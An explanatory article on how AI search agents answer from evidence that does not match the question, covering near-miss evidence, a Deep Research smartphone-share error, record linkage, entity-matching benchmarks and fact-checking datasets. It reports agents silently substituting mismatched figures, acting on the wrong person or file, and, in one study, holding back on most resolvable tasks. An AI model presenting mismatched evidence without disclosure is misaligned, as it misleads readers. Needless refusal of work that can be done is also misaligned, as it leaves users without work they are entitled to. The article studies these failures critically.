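# Teaching AI agents to notice when their evidence does not match the question

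## What it means for evidence not to match the question

A definitional mismatch is a difference between what a question is about and what a source measures or describes. The source may be accurate and still not answer the question. For example, someone who wants to know how many people in Japan own an iPhone might find a count of the web pages loaded on iPhones there. People have always made the mistake of relying on such figures, but it matters more now that they hand whole research tasks to AI systems, because they may never check the sources of the figures those systems report.

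Such a system is a search agent, a language model that issues searches or other tool calls over several steps and then answers from what they return. The model turns the question into a query, the search engine returns a ranked list, and the model opens a result, which adds that result's text to its input. It then either searches again or writes the answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how models use recent evidence, each model worked from a list of ten search results and had only a few tools, for searching, opening a page and finding text. The agent in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) runs for 5 to 30 minutes and returns a report with citations. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens what succeeds, to teach the agent to plan a path, backtrack and react to what it found.

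A mismatch can enter this loop when the model searches or when it writes. A search can return a page about the right country and product but the wrong year, because that page fits the query almost as well as the one the reader needs. Later, the model can copy a number from a page into a sentence and leave out the heading or footnote that explained what the number meant.

### Scope

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, a set of test questions from October 2026, use the word scope for the qualifiers that determine an answer, such as an entity, a time and a location. Statistics and company accounts need a few more. A working list has seven:

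- Entity: which person, firm or place the question is about. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, had 2,091 inhabitants at the 2010 census, and the Adams Township in Coshocton County, also in Ohio, had 790.
- Definition of the quantity: what exactly somebody counted. A phone maker's "share" may be its share of phones sold this year or of phones in people's pockets.
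- Time: Nebraska's basic minimum wage was $4.25 an hour on January 1, 1997 and $5.15 a year later.
- Place: a question about France, and a survey average for the whole European Union.
- Population: who or what is in the count. A question may concern all South Koreans, and the source only teenagers.
- Unit or accounting basis: Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a person who loads one page in browser A and 500 in browser B. Counted by visitors, each browser has 50%. Counted by page views, A has less than 1%.
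- Condition: *Star Wars: The Last Jedi* came out as a digital download on March 13, 2018, and on Blu-ray and DVD on March 27.

These kinds of mismatch overlap. The difference between page views and phones could be called one of definition or one of unit, and either label is fine as long as the writer states the difference. Two figures also often differ in several ways at once. Fortune's *Did Samsung just overtake Apple in global Web usage* (2013) compared a claim by Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that iOS led Android in web usage by 58% to 25%, with a count by the analytics firm Statcounter in which Android led by 29% to 25%. Cook's figures came from NetApplications, which included tablets and weighted each country by its internet use, while Statcounter counted only smartphones and applied no weights. According to Statcounter, NetApplications also counted unique visitors rather than page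 views. With these differences in method, the figures could disagree even if neither firm made an error.

### Near-miss evidence and its neighbours

Wang and colleagues write *s* for the scope of the question and *v(s)* for the true value at that scope. Another scope, *s′*, differs from *s* in exactly one qualifier and has the true value *v(s′)*. If *v(s′)* differs from *v(s)*, it is the lure, the wrong answer that evidence about *s′* suggests. For the question about Nebraska in 1997, *v(s)* is $4.25. Changing the year to 1998 gives *s′*, and the lure is $5.15.

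A piece of evidence then consists of the scope it describes and the value it gives. The first three rows below follow Wang and colleagues, and the last two extend their scheme to evidence that gives no value.

| Evidence | Pair | Example | True? | Fits the question's scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | ⟨*s*, *v(s)*⟩ | On January 1, 1997, Nebraska's rate was $4.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Near-miss | ⟨*s′*, *v(s′)*⟩ | On January 1, 1998, Nebraska's rate was $5.15 | Yes | No |
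| False | ⟨*s*, *v(s′)*⟩ | On January 1, 1997, Nebraska's rate was $5.15 | No | Yes |
| Incomplete | ⟨*s*, no value⟩ | Nebraska had a minimum wage on January 1, 1997 | Yes | Yes |
| Irrelevant | none | The capital of Nebraska is Lincoln | Yes | No |

False evidence contradicts gold evidence, so a second source can expose it, but near-miss evidence is true and contradicts nothing. The 1997 rate doesn't conflict with the 1998 rate, so a fact-checker will pass the near-miss sentence. Catching it requires comparing the scope of the evidence with the scope of the question, which is a separate check from whether the evidence is true. A near miss is also harder to set aside than irrelevant evidence because it supplies a value of the right type and size. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, six models gave the near-miss value as their answer on 29.3% of questions that they otherwise answered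 correctly.

An honest reader can see when evidence is incomplete. Retrieved material is usually called sufficient context if it contains enough information to answer the question as asked. A near miss is not enough alone, but it can become sufficient when combined with other evidence. If a second page recorded that Nebraska's rate rose by 90 cents during 1997, the agent could subtract that from the 1998 figure to get the 1997 one.

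Ambiguity is a flaw in the question. "What was the population of Adams Township, Ohio, in 2010?" has at least two possible scopes, so it has no single *v(s)*. Neither 2,091 nor 790 is a near miss until someone settles which township the question refers to.

Real cases are messier than the notation in two ways. First, Wang and colleagues hold the attribute fixed (minimum wage, population) and vary the entity, date or place, while many troublesome cases change the attribute itself, as when the question is about phones in use and the evidence is about pages loaded. The notation still works for these cases if the definition of the quantity counts as one of the qualifiers in *s*. Second, their passages state their scope explicitly, while the cues in long real documents may be implicit, as Wang and colleagues note. Even with full control over the text, it can be hard to change one qualifier and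 nothing else. They kept 959 of 1,000 candidate questions on entity, time and place, but only 25 of 100 on conditions, and flaws in the paired conditions accounted for most of the outright rejections.

### Smartphones in Japan

One example appears on OpenAI's launch page for Deep Research, dated February 2, 2025. In the sample prompt, a user asked for "iOS and android adoption rates", interest in language learning, and growth in mobile penetration for twenty countries, to help decide where to sell a translation app for iPhones. The agent returned a table in which the row for Japan gave about 69% iOS and 31% Android under the heading of market share. A note below attributed the smartphone shares to "StatCounter/Statista data (2023–24)".

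The technology analyst Benedict Evans checked that row the same month in *The Deep Research problem*. He pointed out that Statcounter measures traffic, and iPhone owners use their phones more, so its figures overstate the iPhone's share of handsets. Statcounter also did not show 69%, or at least had not in over a year. Statista republishes other firms' data, and Evans traced its Japanese figure to the research firm Kantar Worldpanel, which reported about 63% Android and 36% iOS, close to the reverse of the agent's answer. He did not much trust Kantar's series either, because it swung by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, and the stock of phones in a country does not change that fast. He took the real target to be phones in use, and for that he cited a Japanese regulator's survey that found about 53% Android and 47% iOS.

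There are two faults here, and they call for different remedies.

The prompt never defined "adoption", and the agent never settled on a meaning. Evans lists four candidates: unit sales, the installed base (all phones in use), share of use, and share of spending on apps. In Japan, the leading platform depends on the measure. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（ポイント）*, the key points of a study of mobile operating systems, puts Android ahead on devices, at 53.4% to 46.6%, but Apple ahead on app sales. App Store sales were about ¥1.59 trillion, roughly 60% of the two stores' combined total, against ¥1.04 trillion for Google Play. A company selling an iPhone app might reasonably care more about sales than devices. The prompt's time frame is also ambiguous, because "over the past 10 years" could apply to all the statistics or only the last one. The agent gave a single split per country.

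The other fault is that the number did not match the table's cited sources. The 69% was neither Kantar's figure for iOS nor a recent one from Statcounter, so changing the definition of adoption would not fix the mismatch. Checking the table against the cited pages would expose this error but not the first. If the agent had copied Statcounter's current figure exactly, it would still have presented web traffic as adoption. The two faults may overlap, because Evans's wording does not rule out that Statcounter showed 69% at some earlier date. In that case, part of the problem was that a newer table used an old figure.

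The error affected the agent's advice. OpenAI's agent recommended Japan as an ideal market partly because of its "iPhone dominance", but a platform on 47% of phones is not dominant. Japan might still have been a good choice because of its app spending, but the agent did not make that argument.

Even the regulator's figure may be too old to answer the question. The 53 to 47 split that Evans quoted matches the Commission's, and the Japan Fair Trade Commission's *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（概要）* (2023), a slide summary of the same study, credits its device-based shares to the 2022 edition of a white paper from a research institute of the phone company NTT Docomo. The Commission's own consumer survey cannot measure how common each type of phone is, because it recruited 1,000 iPhone users and 1,000 Android users. If Evans had the Commission's figure in mind, it measured the right quantity but was at least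 two years old when OpenAI published the table. A newer figure may measure the wrong quantity. MacTech's *Apple remains the leader in terms of smartphone market share in Japan* (2026) reports an estimate by Counterpoint Research that the iPhone had 61% of the Japanese smartphone market in February 2026. The article discusses demand during the month, which suggests that the estimate counts sales, and the iPhone could have 61% of sales but a much lower share of phones in use.

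This early-2025 product was built on a version of OpenAI's o3 model, and OpenAI had revised it several times by February 2026. Evans examined one row because it was easy to check. The case clearly shows a kind of error that can occur, but not how often current agents make it.

### Acceptable responses

An agent whose evidence does not match the question has several honest courses:

- Find evidence that matches. This is the best outcome where such evidence exists, and for phones in use in Japan it more or less did.
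- Convert the near figure into the one the reader asked for, showing the calculation and its assumptions.
- Give the near figure and state how it differs from what the reader asked for.
- Ask the reader what they meant. This suits an ambiguous question, and it costs least before a half-hour search begins.
- Abstain, which means decline to answer, and say what is missing.

Conversion needs the most caution, because the assumption can determine the answer. Suppose a traffic count did show that iPhones accounted for 69% of page views from phones in Japan, and suppose that the average iPhone loads *r* times as many pages as the average Android phone. The iPhone's share of phones is then (0.69/*r*) ÷ (0.69/*r* + 0.31). With *r* = 1 the answer is 69%, with *r* = 1.5 it is about 60%, and with *r* = 2.5 it is about 47%. An agent that has a source for *r* can give a useful estimate, and an agent without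 one can still report the traffic figure and explain whether it probably overstates or understates the iPhone's share of phones.

The last option, reporting a disclosed proxy, is often good practice. The exact figure may not exist, or may exist only for another year, and readers can often use a proxy if they know what it measures. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, for example, printed Statcounter's page-view shares next to the device-based shares, with a note that page views per device vary and that this probably explains the gap between the charts. OpenAI's sample table also contains some decent disclosures. It labels the figure of 86% in favour of learning languages, given for both France and Italy, as an EU average, and a note explains that "mobile penetration" means smartphone ownership. For comparison, OpenAI also printed the reply of its chat model GPT-4o to the same prompt, which was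 less detailed but more candid about interest in language learning. That reply stated that percentages were "not readily available" and offered downloads of the language app Duolingo, about 14.3 million in July 2024, as an indication.

In a silent substitution, an agent answers from near-miss evidence without telling the reader that it differs from what was asked. The fault lies in not telling them, because neither the reader nor anyone who later quotes the number can correct for a difference they do not know about. People do this too. The Commission found that 82.7% of the Android users in its survey used Google Play and that the store accounted for 97.4% of their app downloads. The legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's *Japan FTC Published Report on Mobile OS and App Distribution Sector Inquiry* gives Google Play's share on Android as 97.4% but omits that the figure counts downloads. A reader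 who took it as the share of users would be wrong by almost 15 points, while appearing to have a government study's support.

A flag has to state how the evidence differs from the question. The tilde in "~69%" indicates only rounding, and naming the source helps only readers who already know what it measures. A short phrase such as "share of web page views, not of phones in use" is enough. The opposite error is over-flagging, which is warning about a difference that does not exist or cannot affect the answer. Someone who asks for the population of Adams Township in 2010 does not need to know that the census counted people as of April 1.

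## Deciding whether two records describe the same thing

A search agent that finds a population figure for Adams Township, Ohio, must work out which of the two townships it describes. This is an example of deciding whether two records or mentions refer to the same person, organisation or thing. Statisticians have studied such decisions since at least the 1950s under the name record linkage, and computer scientists mostly call the task entity resolution. The theory provides a way to score partial agreement and treats "not sure" as a proper answer. The experiments are also useful because, in the hard cases, the wrong candidate looks almost exactly like the right one.

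### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Two files about people often lack a shared identifier such as a National Insurance number. According to *intro to probabilistic linkage*, a tutorial on the model behind the linkage software Splink, the usual substitute is a combination of fields such as name, gender and date of birth, none of which is unique alone. In *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter set out a general rule for deciding whether two records match by comparing such fields.

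The model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people mistype, marry and move house. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. If the field agrees, its weight is log₂(*m*/*u*). If it disagrees, its weight is log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The sum of the weights is the base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so each extra point doubles the ratio. The ratio is how many times as common this pattern of agreement is among true matches as among non-matches.

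Suppose names have *m* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.01, and birth years have *m* = 0.90 and *u* = 0.02. Two records have the same name but different birth years. The matching name adds log₂(0.95/0.01), about 6.6, and the differing birth years add log₂(0.10/0.98), about −3.3. The total is about 3.3, so this pattern is nearly ten times as common among matches as among non-matches.

The rule then compares the total with two thresholds. A pair is a link if its total is at or above the upper threshold, a non-link if it is at or below the lower threshold, and a "possible link" for a person to review if it is in between. With thresholds of 0 and 6, the rule classifies the four possible patterns as follows.

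| Name | Birth year | Share of true matches | Share of non-matches | Total weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 85.5% | 0.02% | +12.1 | Link |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 9.5% | 0.98% | +3.3 | Possible link |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 4.5% | 1.98% | +1.2 | Possible link |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 0.5% | 97.02% | −7.6 | Non-link |

These thresholds wrongly link 0.02% of the non-matches and wrongly reject 0.5% of the matches. In practice, the user first decides how many errors of each kind are tolerable, then sets the thresholds accordingly. Lahiri and Law (2015) state in *Record Linkage* that, for given limits on the two error rates, no other rule sends fewer pairs to human review than the model's.

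Two records can have a positive total and still probably not match. Suppose two files each list the same 1,000 people. They form a million pairs, of which only 1,000 are true matches. The pattern "same name, different birth year" appears in 95 of the matches and about 9,800 of the non-matches, so a pair that shows it has about a 1% chance of being a match. Even among the pairs that the rule links, about 200 of 1,055 are wrong. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* notes that the model uses error rates but leaves out how common matches are. Bayes' theorem accounts for this by multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds of a match.

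Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent of each other among matches and among non-matches. According to Teradata's *Background*, a page of software documentation, Fellegi and Sunter proved their rule optimal under this condition. Real fields often violate it. If the two files also recorded age, with the same *m* and *u* as birth year, the same discrepancy would count twice. The total in the example would drop from 3.3 to just below 0, and a possible link would become a non-link without any new evidence. Search agents can make the same mistake when several pages agree. Statista's figure for smartphones in Japan came from Kantar, so finding the number on both sites would have added almost no evidence.

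The middle category is an early form of flagging. Fellegi and Sunter reserved it for pairs with "insufficient evidence to justify either of these decisions" at the chosen error rates, but they also treated it as a drawback. A rule that sent every pair to a clerk would make no mistakes but would be useless, and over-flagging has the same problem. The clerk cannot tell what is wrong with a pair from the label "possible link", but can from the weights, which in the example show that the birth year is the field to check.

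### Language models as matchers

Comparing every record in one large file with every record in another takes too long, so matching software first picks out plausible pairs, a step known as blocking, and then examines each one. A search agent does something similar when it retrieves a list of results and then reads them.

Products are a hard case for both stages. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, point out that "Jon" and "John" are often the same man, while a 128GB phone and a 256GB phone are always different products. Exact-word search keeps such codes apart but can miss that "1TB" and "1000GB" are the same. Embedding search, which turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for nearby lists, handles different wording better but tends to place a PlayStation 4 next to a PlayStation 5. In their tests, embedding search produced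 more false matches than word search. The Nebraska wage example is a near miss of this kind, with one token different and everything else the same.

Language models do very well at the second stage in some settings. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar registers. Analysts had judged most of the pairs by hand. The paper scored matchers by F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found). OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rule-based matcher the OpenSanctions database had used in production.

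Those scores somewhat overstate how well every method works. A third of the pairs are matches by construction, and a program that answered "match" every time would score 87%. The non-matches give a clearer comparison: based on the error counts that Smith and colleagues report, the rules wrongly matched about 62% of them and GPT-4o about 4%. Part of that gap was deliberate, because OpenSanctions had set its rules to catch every possible match and leave the rejections to analysts. The rules failed, for example, on two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both named Khalid Mehmood. Only their fathers' names, home districts and identity numbers tell them apart, and the rules gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1.

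On an easier set, *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) found that a language model did no better overall than a rule that matches two product listings if they share a fifth of their words. Their F1 scores were 0.948 and 0.950, but they made different mistakes. The rule alone was right on 67 pairs, and the model alone on 64. In some of the pairs the model got wrong, it gave too little weight to an identical product code. The scores imply that the rule wrongly matched only about six of roughly 1,100 non-matching pairs. Few of those pairs must have been near-duplicates, so the test shows little about how well either method handles them.

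Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained versions of the open model Qwen3 on nine datasets and deliberately included hard cases, such as non-matching pairs with very similar text. Two of the datasets are product sets, one with 20% hard cases and the other with 80%. The F1 of their best matcher fell from 88.9 on the first to 83.9 on the second. GPT-4.1-mini, which they did not train for the task, fell from 87.3 to 82.2. A matcher that encodes each record separately and then compares the results fell from 76.2 to 69.4. Embedding search works the same way, so a search index is likely to confuse near-duplicates that a model could separate by reading both texts together. *BEACON* (2026) reports a similar decline on the same product data and adds that some of these pairs are close enough for human annotators to disagree.

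Making the model bigger did not reliably improve matching, and it mattered less than training on near misses. In a set of film records, Zhang and colleagues found that a shared title was an almost perfect sign of a match in the training data, where only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs had the same title. In the test data, 28.7% of the non-matching pairs did. One such pair is two records for *From Time to Time*, with the same director but different release years and running times. For matchers that read both records together and output a score, precision fell from 96.9% with 0.6 billion parameters to 76.4% with 8 billion, although the larger model's results varied a lot between runs. The larger models had relied more on the title. When Zhang and colleagues redistributed the data so that training included more same-title pairs, F1 rose to about 98 at every model size.

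These newer systems take a step backwards by dropping the "possible link" option. Zhang and colleagues had their generative matchers answer yes or no, and Smith and colleagues allowed only "positive" or "negative". Smith and colleagues themselves name review of uncertain cases as one likely source of further gains.

### Entities that share a name

Search agents usually start from a name in a question, not from two tidy records to compare. They can confuse the intended person or thing with another of the same name when they search, write, or act.

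Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested the first of these in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*. They built AmbER sets, which are groups of questions about people or things that share a name. Each question contains enough information to identify which one it is about. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" can only be about the trombonist, yet one retriever (the component that fetches documents) ranked the president first and the trombonist sixth. In a small check, seven people chose the right document out of three almost every time. The best retrievers scored between 74% and 80% on the same questions.

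Popularity explained much of the failure. Chen and colleagues ranked the entities sharing each name by Wikipedia page views and reported that retrievers were about twice as likely to fetch wrong documents for the less popular ones. In their detailed figures, a document about a namesake outranked the right one 2.2 to 10 times as often for the less popular entities, depending on the retriever and the task. The gap mostly disappeared once the reading model had the right document. These retrievers are now old, but the same problem could plausibly affect any agent researching a small company that shares its name with something famous.

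In AmbigDocs, by contrast, the question itself is ambiguous and the model receives documents about several bearers of the name. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, made 36,098 such questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and sorted the answers into five categories:

- Complete: the model gives every answer in the documents and says which entity each belongs to.
- Partial: it gives some of the answers, each with its entity.
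- No answer: it abstains.
- Ambiguous: it gives one answer without saying which entity it is about.
- Merged: it gives several answers without keeping the entities apart.

One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B merged them into one man who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 answered ambiguously, giving Felix's dates but calling him only "Senator Grundy".

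| Model | Complete | Partial | No answer | Ambiguous | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 2% | 4% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 5% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 8% | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 7% | 19% | 20% |

The categories correspond well to silent substitution. A partial answer is incomplete, but the reader can see whom it describes. An ambiguous answer doesn't say which entity it describes, and a merged answer treats several entities as one. Ambiguous and merged answers together made up 23% to 46% of the total, depending on the model. The models could usually find the answer when Lee and colleagues gave them only one of the documents, so their difficulty was in keeping several entities apart. The problem was also partly habit. When the prompt included two worked examples of complete answers, GPT-4's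 share of complete answers rose from 39% to 59% and its share of ambiguous ones fell from 12% to 3%. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and the percentages come from an automatic classifier that sometimes mistook ambiguous answers for partial ones.

An agent that confuses two names may do more damage if it can send email or delete files than if it only writes text. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied cases where an agent picks the right tool but applies it to the wrong target, such as the wrong Alex. They wrote 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers, and ran them on five models with six ways of controlling the agent, for 1,800 runs. The agent never used the wrong tool. It chose the wrong target in 26% of runs when it acted directly, and just as often when it was given a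 list of retrieved candidates. The errors were concentrated in a few of the eight conditions.

| Condition | What made the target unclear | Wrong target, acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Nothing | 0% |
| Name collision | Several people or objects with the same or similar names | 20% |
| Document version | Several versions or similar titles | 0% |
| Temporal | The target depends on a date, version or instance of an event | 100% |
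| Account collision | Several customer accounts or subsidiaries | 0% |
| Near duplicate | Almost identical titles or descriptions | 0% |
| Cross-system | One name used in several systems | 20% |
| True ambiguity | No available information settles it | 100% |

The 100% in the direct setting follows from the study's design, because the agent had to act without asking a question and Suresh Babu and Indukuri counted any action on a truly ambiguous task as wrong. The temporal tasks, also at 100%, did have a right answer. All five models missed it every time, typically by moving an internal meeting about a product launch when the user meant the launch itself. A result that uniform may reflect how the tasks were written as much as how models handle dates.

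Two of the six methods let the agent decline to act. The simpler one, a confidence gate, allows an action only if the best candidate scores above a minimum and beats the runner-up by a set margin. It resembles Fellegi and Sunter's upper threshold, but adds the margin because a name can fit two candidates equally well. Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the gate through prompts, without calculating calibrated scores. It eliminated wrong targets, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74% to 31.7%.

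The gated agent held back in 68.3% of runs, but only 8.3% of runs involved a task that nobody could have resolved without asking. In the other runs where it held back, 60% of the total, the instruction and the available records did identify a target, so the caution was unnecessary. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked for clarification needlessly, but they checked this only on the unambiguous tasks. An agent that deletes files may be right to stop that often, but one that answers questions would be flagging far too often.

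### Same entity, different measure

Entity resolution is used to decide whether two records describe the same thing, which nobody doubted in the Japanese smartphone example. A matcher that compared Statcounter's figure with the regulator's by country, product and a label such as "market share" would confidently link them, because it would not compare how each quantity was defined.

Schema matching is the separate task of lining up columns from different sources, and Zhang and colleagues test something close to it with a set of book records. In 82% of the matching test pairs, the two records had a combination of fields that never appeared in training. The largest of the matchers that output a score found only 51% of the matches, while one that wrote its answer as text found 85%. But the difficulty came from which fields each record had, since a field such as publisher meant the same thing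 in both sources. Smith and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Moslemi and colleagues separate differences in how records represent a fact from differences in what they mean, and find few benchmarks that test both together.

Some assumptions used in record matching are also wrong for statistics. Smith and colleagues told their models to look for conflicts, treat missing fields as normal and answer "positive" unless they found a contradiction. This is sensible for a sanctions list, where most records have only a few fields filled in. But if a web page gives a "share" without specifying what it is a share of, a model following the same instructions would accept the figure because nothing contradicts it.

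The additive score causes a deeper problem, because it lets agreement in some fields outweigh disagreement in another. That suits records of people, since a different birth year may be a typing error. But if a question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage in 1997 and the evidence gives the 1998 figure, the state, quantity and unit all agree, and the years really do differ. The model can account for this if *m* for the year is almost 1. With *u* still at 0.02, a disagreement subtracts about 9.9 points when *m* is 0.999, compared with 3.3 when *m* is 0.90. The penalty grows without limit as *m* approaches 1, at which point a single disagreement rules out a match.

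But if every difference vetoed a match, the agent would again give the pointless warning about the census date. Whether a difference matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Entity resolution avoids this complication because two records either belong to the same person or don't, whatever the purpose. Someone asking whether iPhones are common in Japan can use either the traffic figure or the device figure, but someone asking which platform is on more phones can't treat the two as interchangeable.

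## What fact-checkers' records show about misapplied sources

Professional fact-checkers judge whether a difference between a source and a claim matters. Many of the false claims they examine cite a real study or statistic that measured something else. Researchers have turned thousands of fact-checking articles into datasets for training and testing models. These datasets contain real mismatches that fact-checkers thought worth correcting, but they cannot show how common mismatches are, because fact-checkers choose which claims to check.

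### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A fact-checking dataset usually pairs each claim with evidence and a verdict. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) does this for 4,568 claims from the articles of 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator extracted the claim from the article. A second broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third chose a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the last two steps, and the team dropped any claim that remained in dispute.

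The first annotator also had to add details that limited the claim's scope, such as place or date. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria because the speaker was running for president there. For a claim that Israel "already had 50% of its population vaccinated", the annotator recorded the date. A model tested on this dataset is therefore given details that a search agent would often have to work out.

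The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. When a second group repeated the work on 100 claims, the two sets of verdicts had an agreement score of 0.619, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the test set, 62% of the claims are refuted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this imbalance to journalists' tendency to pick false or misleading claims.

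### Mismatches behind the labels

*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) checked 279 scientific claims against 500,000 research abstracts. Four models picked out the abstracts most likely to support or refute each claim, and annotators with degrees in biology-related fields judged them. The annotators also compared how specific the claim and the abstract were in 206 pairs, and found a mismatch in 91 of them (44%).

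| Evidence compared with the claim | Pairs | Example of a claim | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 115 | Mitochondria play a major role in regulating calcium | The same |
| More specific | 53 | Teaching hospitals provide better care | Survival of women with gynaecological cancer |
| More general | 18 | Certain mutations in a gene are linked to relapse of one type of leukaemia | Resistance to chemotherapy in general |
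| Closely related | 20 | Near-infrared light reaches deeper in one kind of microscopy | A different imaging technique |

The mismatches were more common where evidence was scarce: based on the paper's counts, they made up 58% of the pairs for less-studied claims and 35% for well-studied ones. Because models rather than journalists selected these abstracts, the figures are closer to what an agent might find in a search, at least in biomedicine.

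The verdicts do not reveal these mismatches. Wadden and colleagues followed a convention from FEVER, an earlier dataset built on Wikipedia:

| | Evidence narrower than the claim | Evidence broader than the claim |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Supports | Not enough information |
| Against | Not enough information | Refutes |

Under these rules, the finding about gynaecological cancer supports the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care. The rules are logical if a claim means "in at least one case". But most people would read the hospital claim as being about care in general, and for them the cancer study is a near miss labelled "supports". The label "not enough information" has a different problem, because it covers both near misses and cases where there is no relevant study.

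The annotators also rewrote each mismatched claim to fit its evidence. The hospital claim, for example, became one about "better gynecological cancer care". A reader can compare the two versions to see exactly where the original claim departed from the evidence.

Mismatches can also make sources seem to disagree. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and opposing evidence, and Wadden and colleagues traced many of these conflicts to differences in specificity. One claim was that weight-loss surgery harms mental health. The supporting study found more self-harm and more use of psychiatric services after surgery, while the opposing one found improvements in depressive symptoms and self-esteem. Both findings could be right because the studies measured different outcomes.

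The fourth verdict in AVeriTeC, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, covers some of these cases. It applies when sources disagree, but also when a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. The annotators' guidelines give the example "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed. This example has little in common with a disagreement between sources, since nothing in Alice's record contradicts the claim.

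Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a system that classified each answer as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and chose the fourth verdict whenever it found both supporting and refuting answers. Even with the annotators' own evidence, its F1 on that verdict was only 0.15, compared with 0.74 on refuted claims. It often classified answers that only added context as refutations.

Newer systems do better overall. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave agents instructions distilled from the news agency AFP's fact-checking guidelines. Their most accurate agent, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the right verdict for 76.9% of AVeriTeC's development claims. Always answering "refuted" would have scored about 61%. The agent's macro-F1, which weights all four verdicts equally, was only 47.7%, so it must have done badly on at least one of the less common verdicts.

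### The missing premise

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) records what is wrong with each claim as well as the verdict. The researchers collected 527 articles from HealthFeedback, which works with scientists to review health claims, and annotators examined 8,695 links in them for studies that a claim had misrepresented. The dataset has 184 arguments, each consisting of a false claim and the real study it misrepresents. Together, the arguments contain 435 reasoning gaps, where the study does not support a step that the claim requires.

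Each argument has these parts:

- *c̄* is the inaccurate claim.
- *p*₀ is the accurate premise, something the study really reports.
- *s*ᵢ is the study context, a fact about the study that exposes gap *i*.
- *p̄*ᵢ is the false premise that would bridge gap *i*, which is usually unstated.
- *f*ᵢ is the type of fallacy in that premise, from a list of nine.

The accurate premise supports the claim only when combined with the false premises: {*p*₀, *p̄*₁, …, *p̄*ₙ} ⇒ *c̄*. The arrow means strong support rather than logical proof, because studies rarely prove anything strictly. Every gap needs its own false premise, so refuting any one of them breaks the argument.

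One of the claims, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, relies on a study from 2005, long before the disease existed. Researchers infected laboratory cells with a coronavirus and added chloroquine, a related drug. Low concentrations cut infection by half, and high ones by up to 94%. The accurate premise is therefore that chloroquine reduced infection with "the coronavirus", and at least three false premises are needed to get from that to the claim.

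| Study context | Unstated false premise | Fallacy | Qualifier that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiments used cell cultures | What works in cells works in people, who are made of cells | Composition | Population |
| The virus was SARS-CoV-1 | The virus that causes COVID-19 responds in the same way | False equivalence | Entity |
| The drug was chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect | False equivalence | Entity |

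The quantity differs too, because having fewer infected cells is not the same as curing patients. The premise is accurate, but its wording leaves out most of these differences. An agent that had read only a search snippet about chloroquine reducing coronavirus infection could not know that the result came from cells and an older virus.

This kind of reconstruction does not establish what the person who made the claim was thinking. Glockner and colleagues point out that someone who skimmed the study may never have learned that it used cell cultures.

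### How far people agree about a mismatch

Glockner and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.728 on whether a link led to a misrepresented study, but only 0.520 on the type of fallacy, even though the second figure covered only gaps that at least two of them had found. On average, each annotator found 72.5% of the gaps in the final version of an argument, which the team had merged from the annotators' own answers.

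In some of the disagreements, annotators saw the same mismatch but gave it different names. One claim was that the effectiveness of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine had dropped from 100% to 20%. The figures measured protection against infection, but the claim presented them as protection in general. Protection against severe disease remained high. An annotator could call this mismatch false equivalence, for treating mild and severe cases alike, or a fallacy of exclusion, for leaving out the severe cases. Glockner and colleagues accepted such alternatives, and listed 550 acceptable fallacies for the 435 gaps.

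Given an alpha of 0.520, a model should not lose marks for choosing another reasonable category, and a sentence stating the difference is more useful than a category name. The score does not mean that half the mismatches are unreal.

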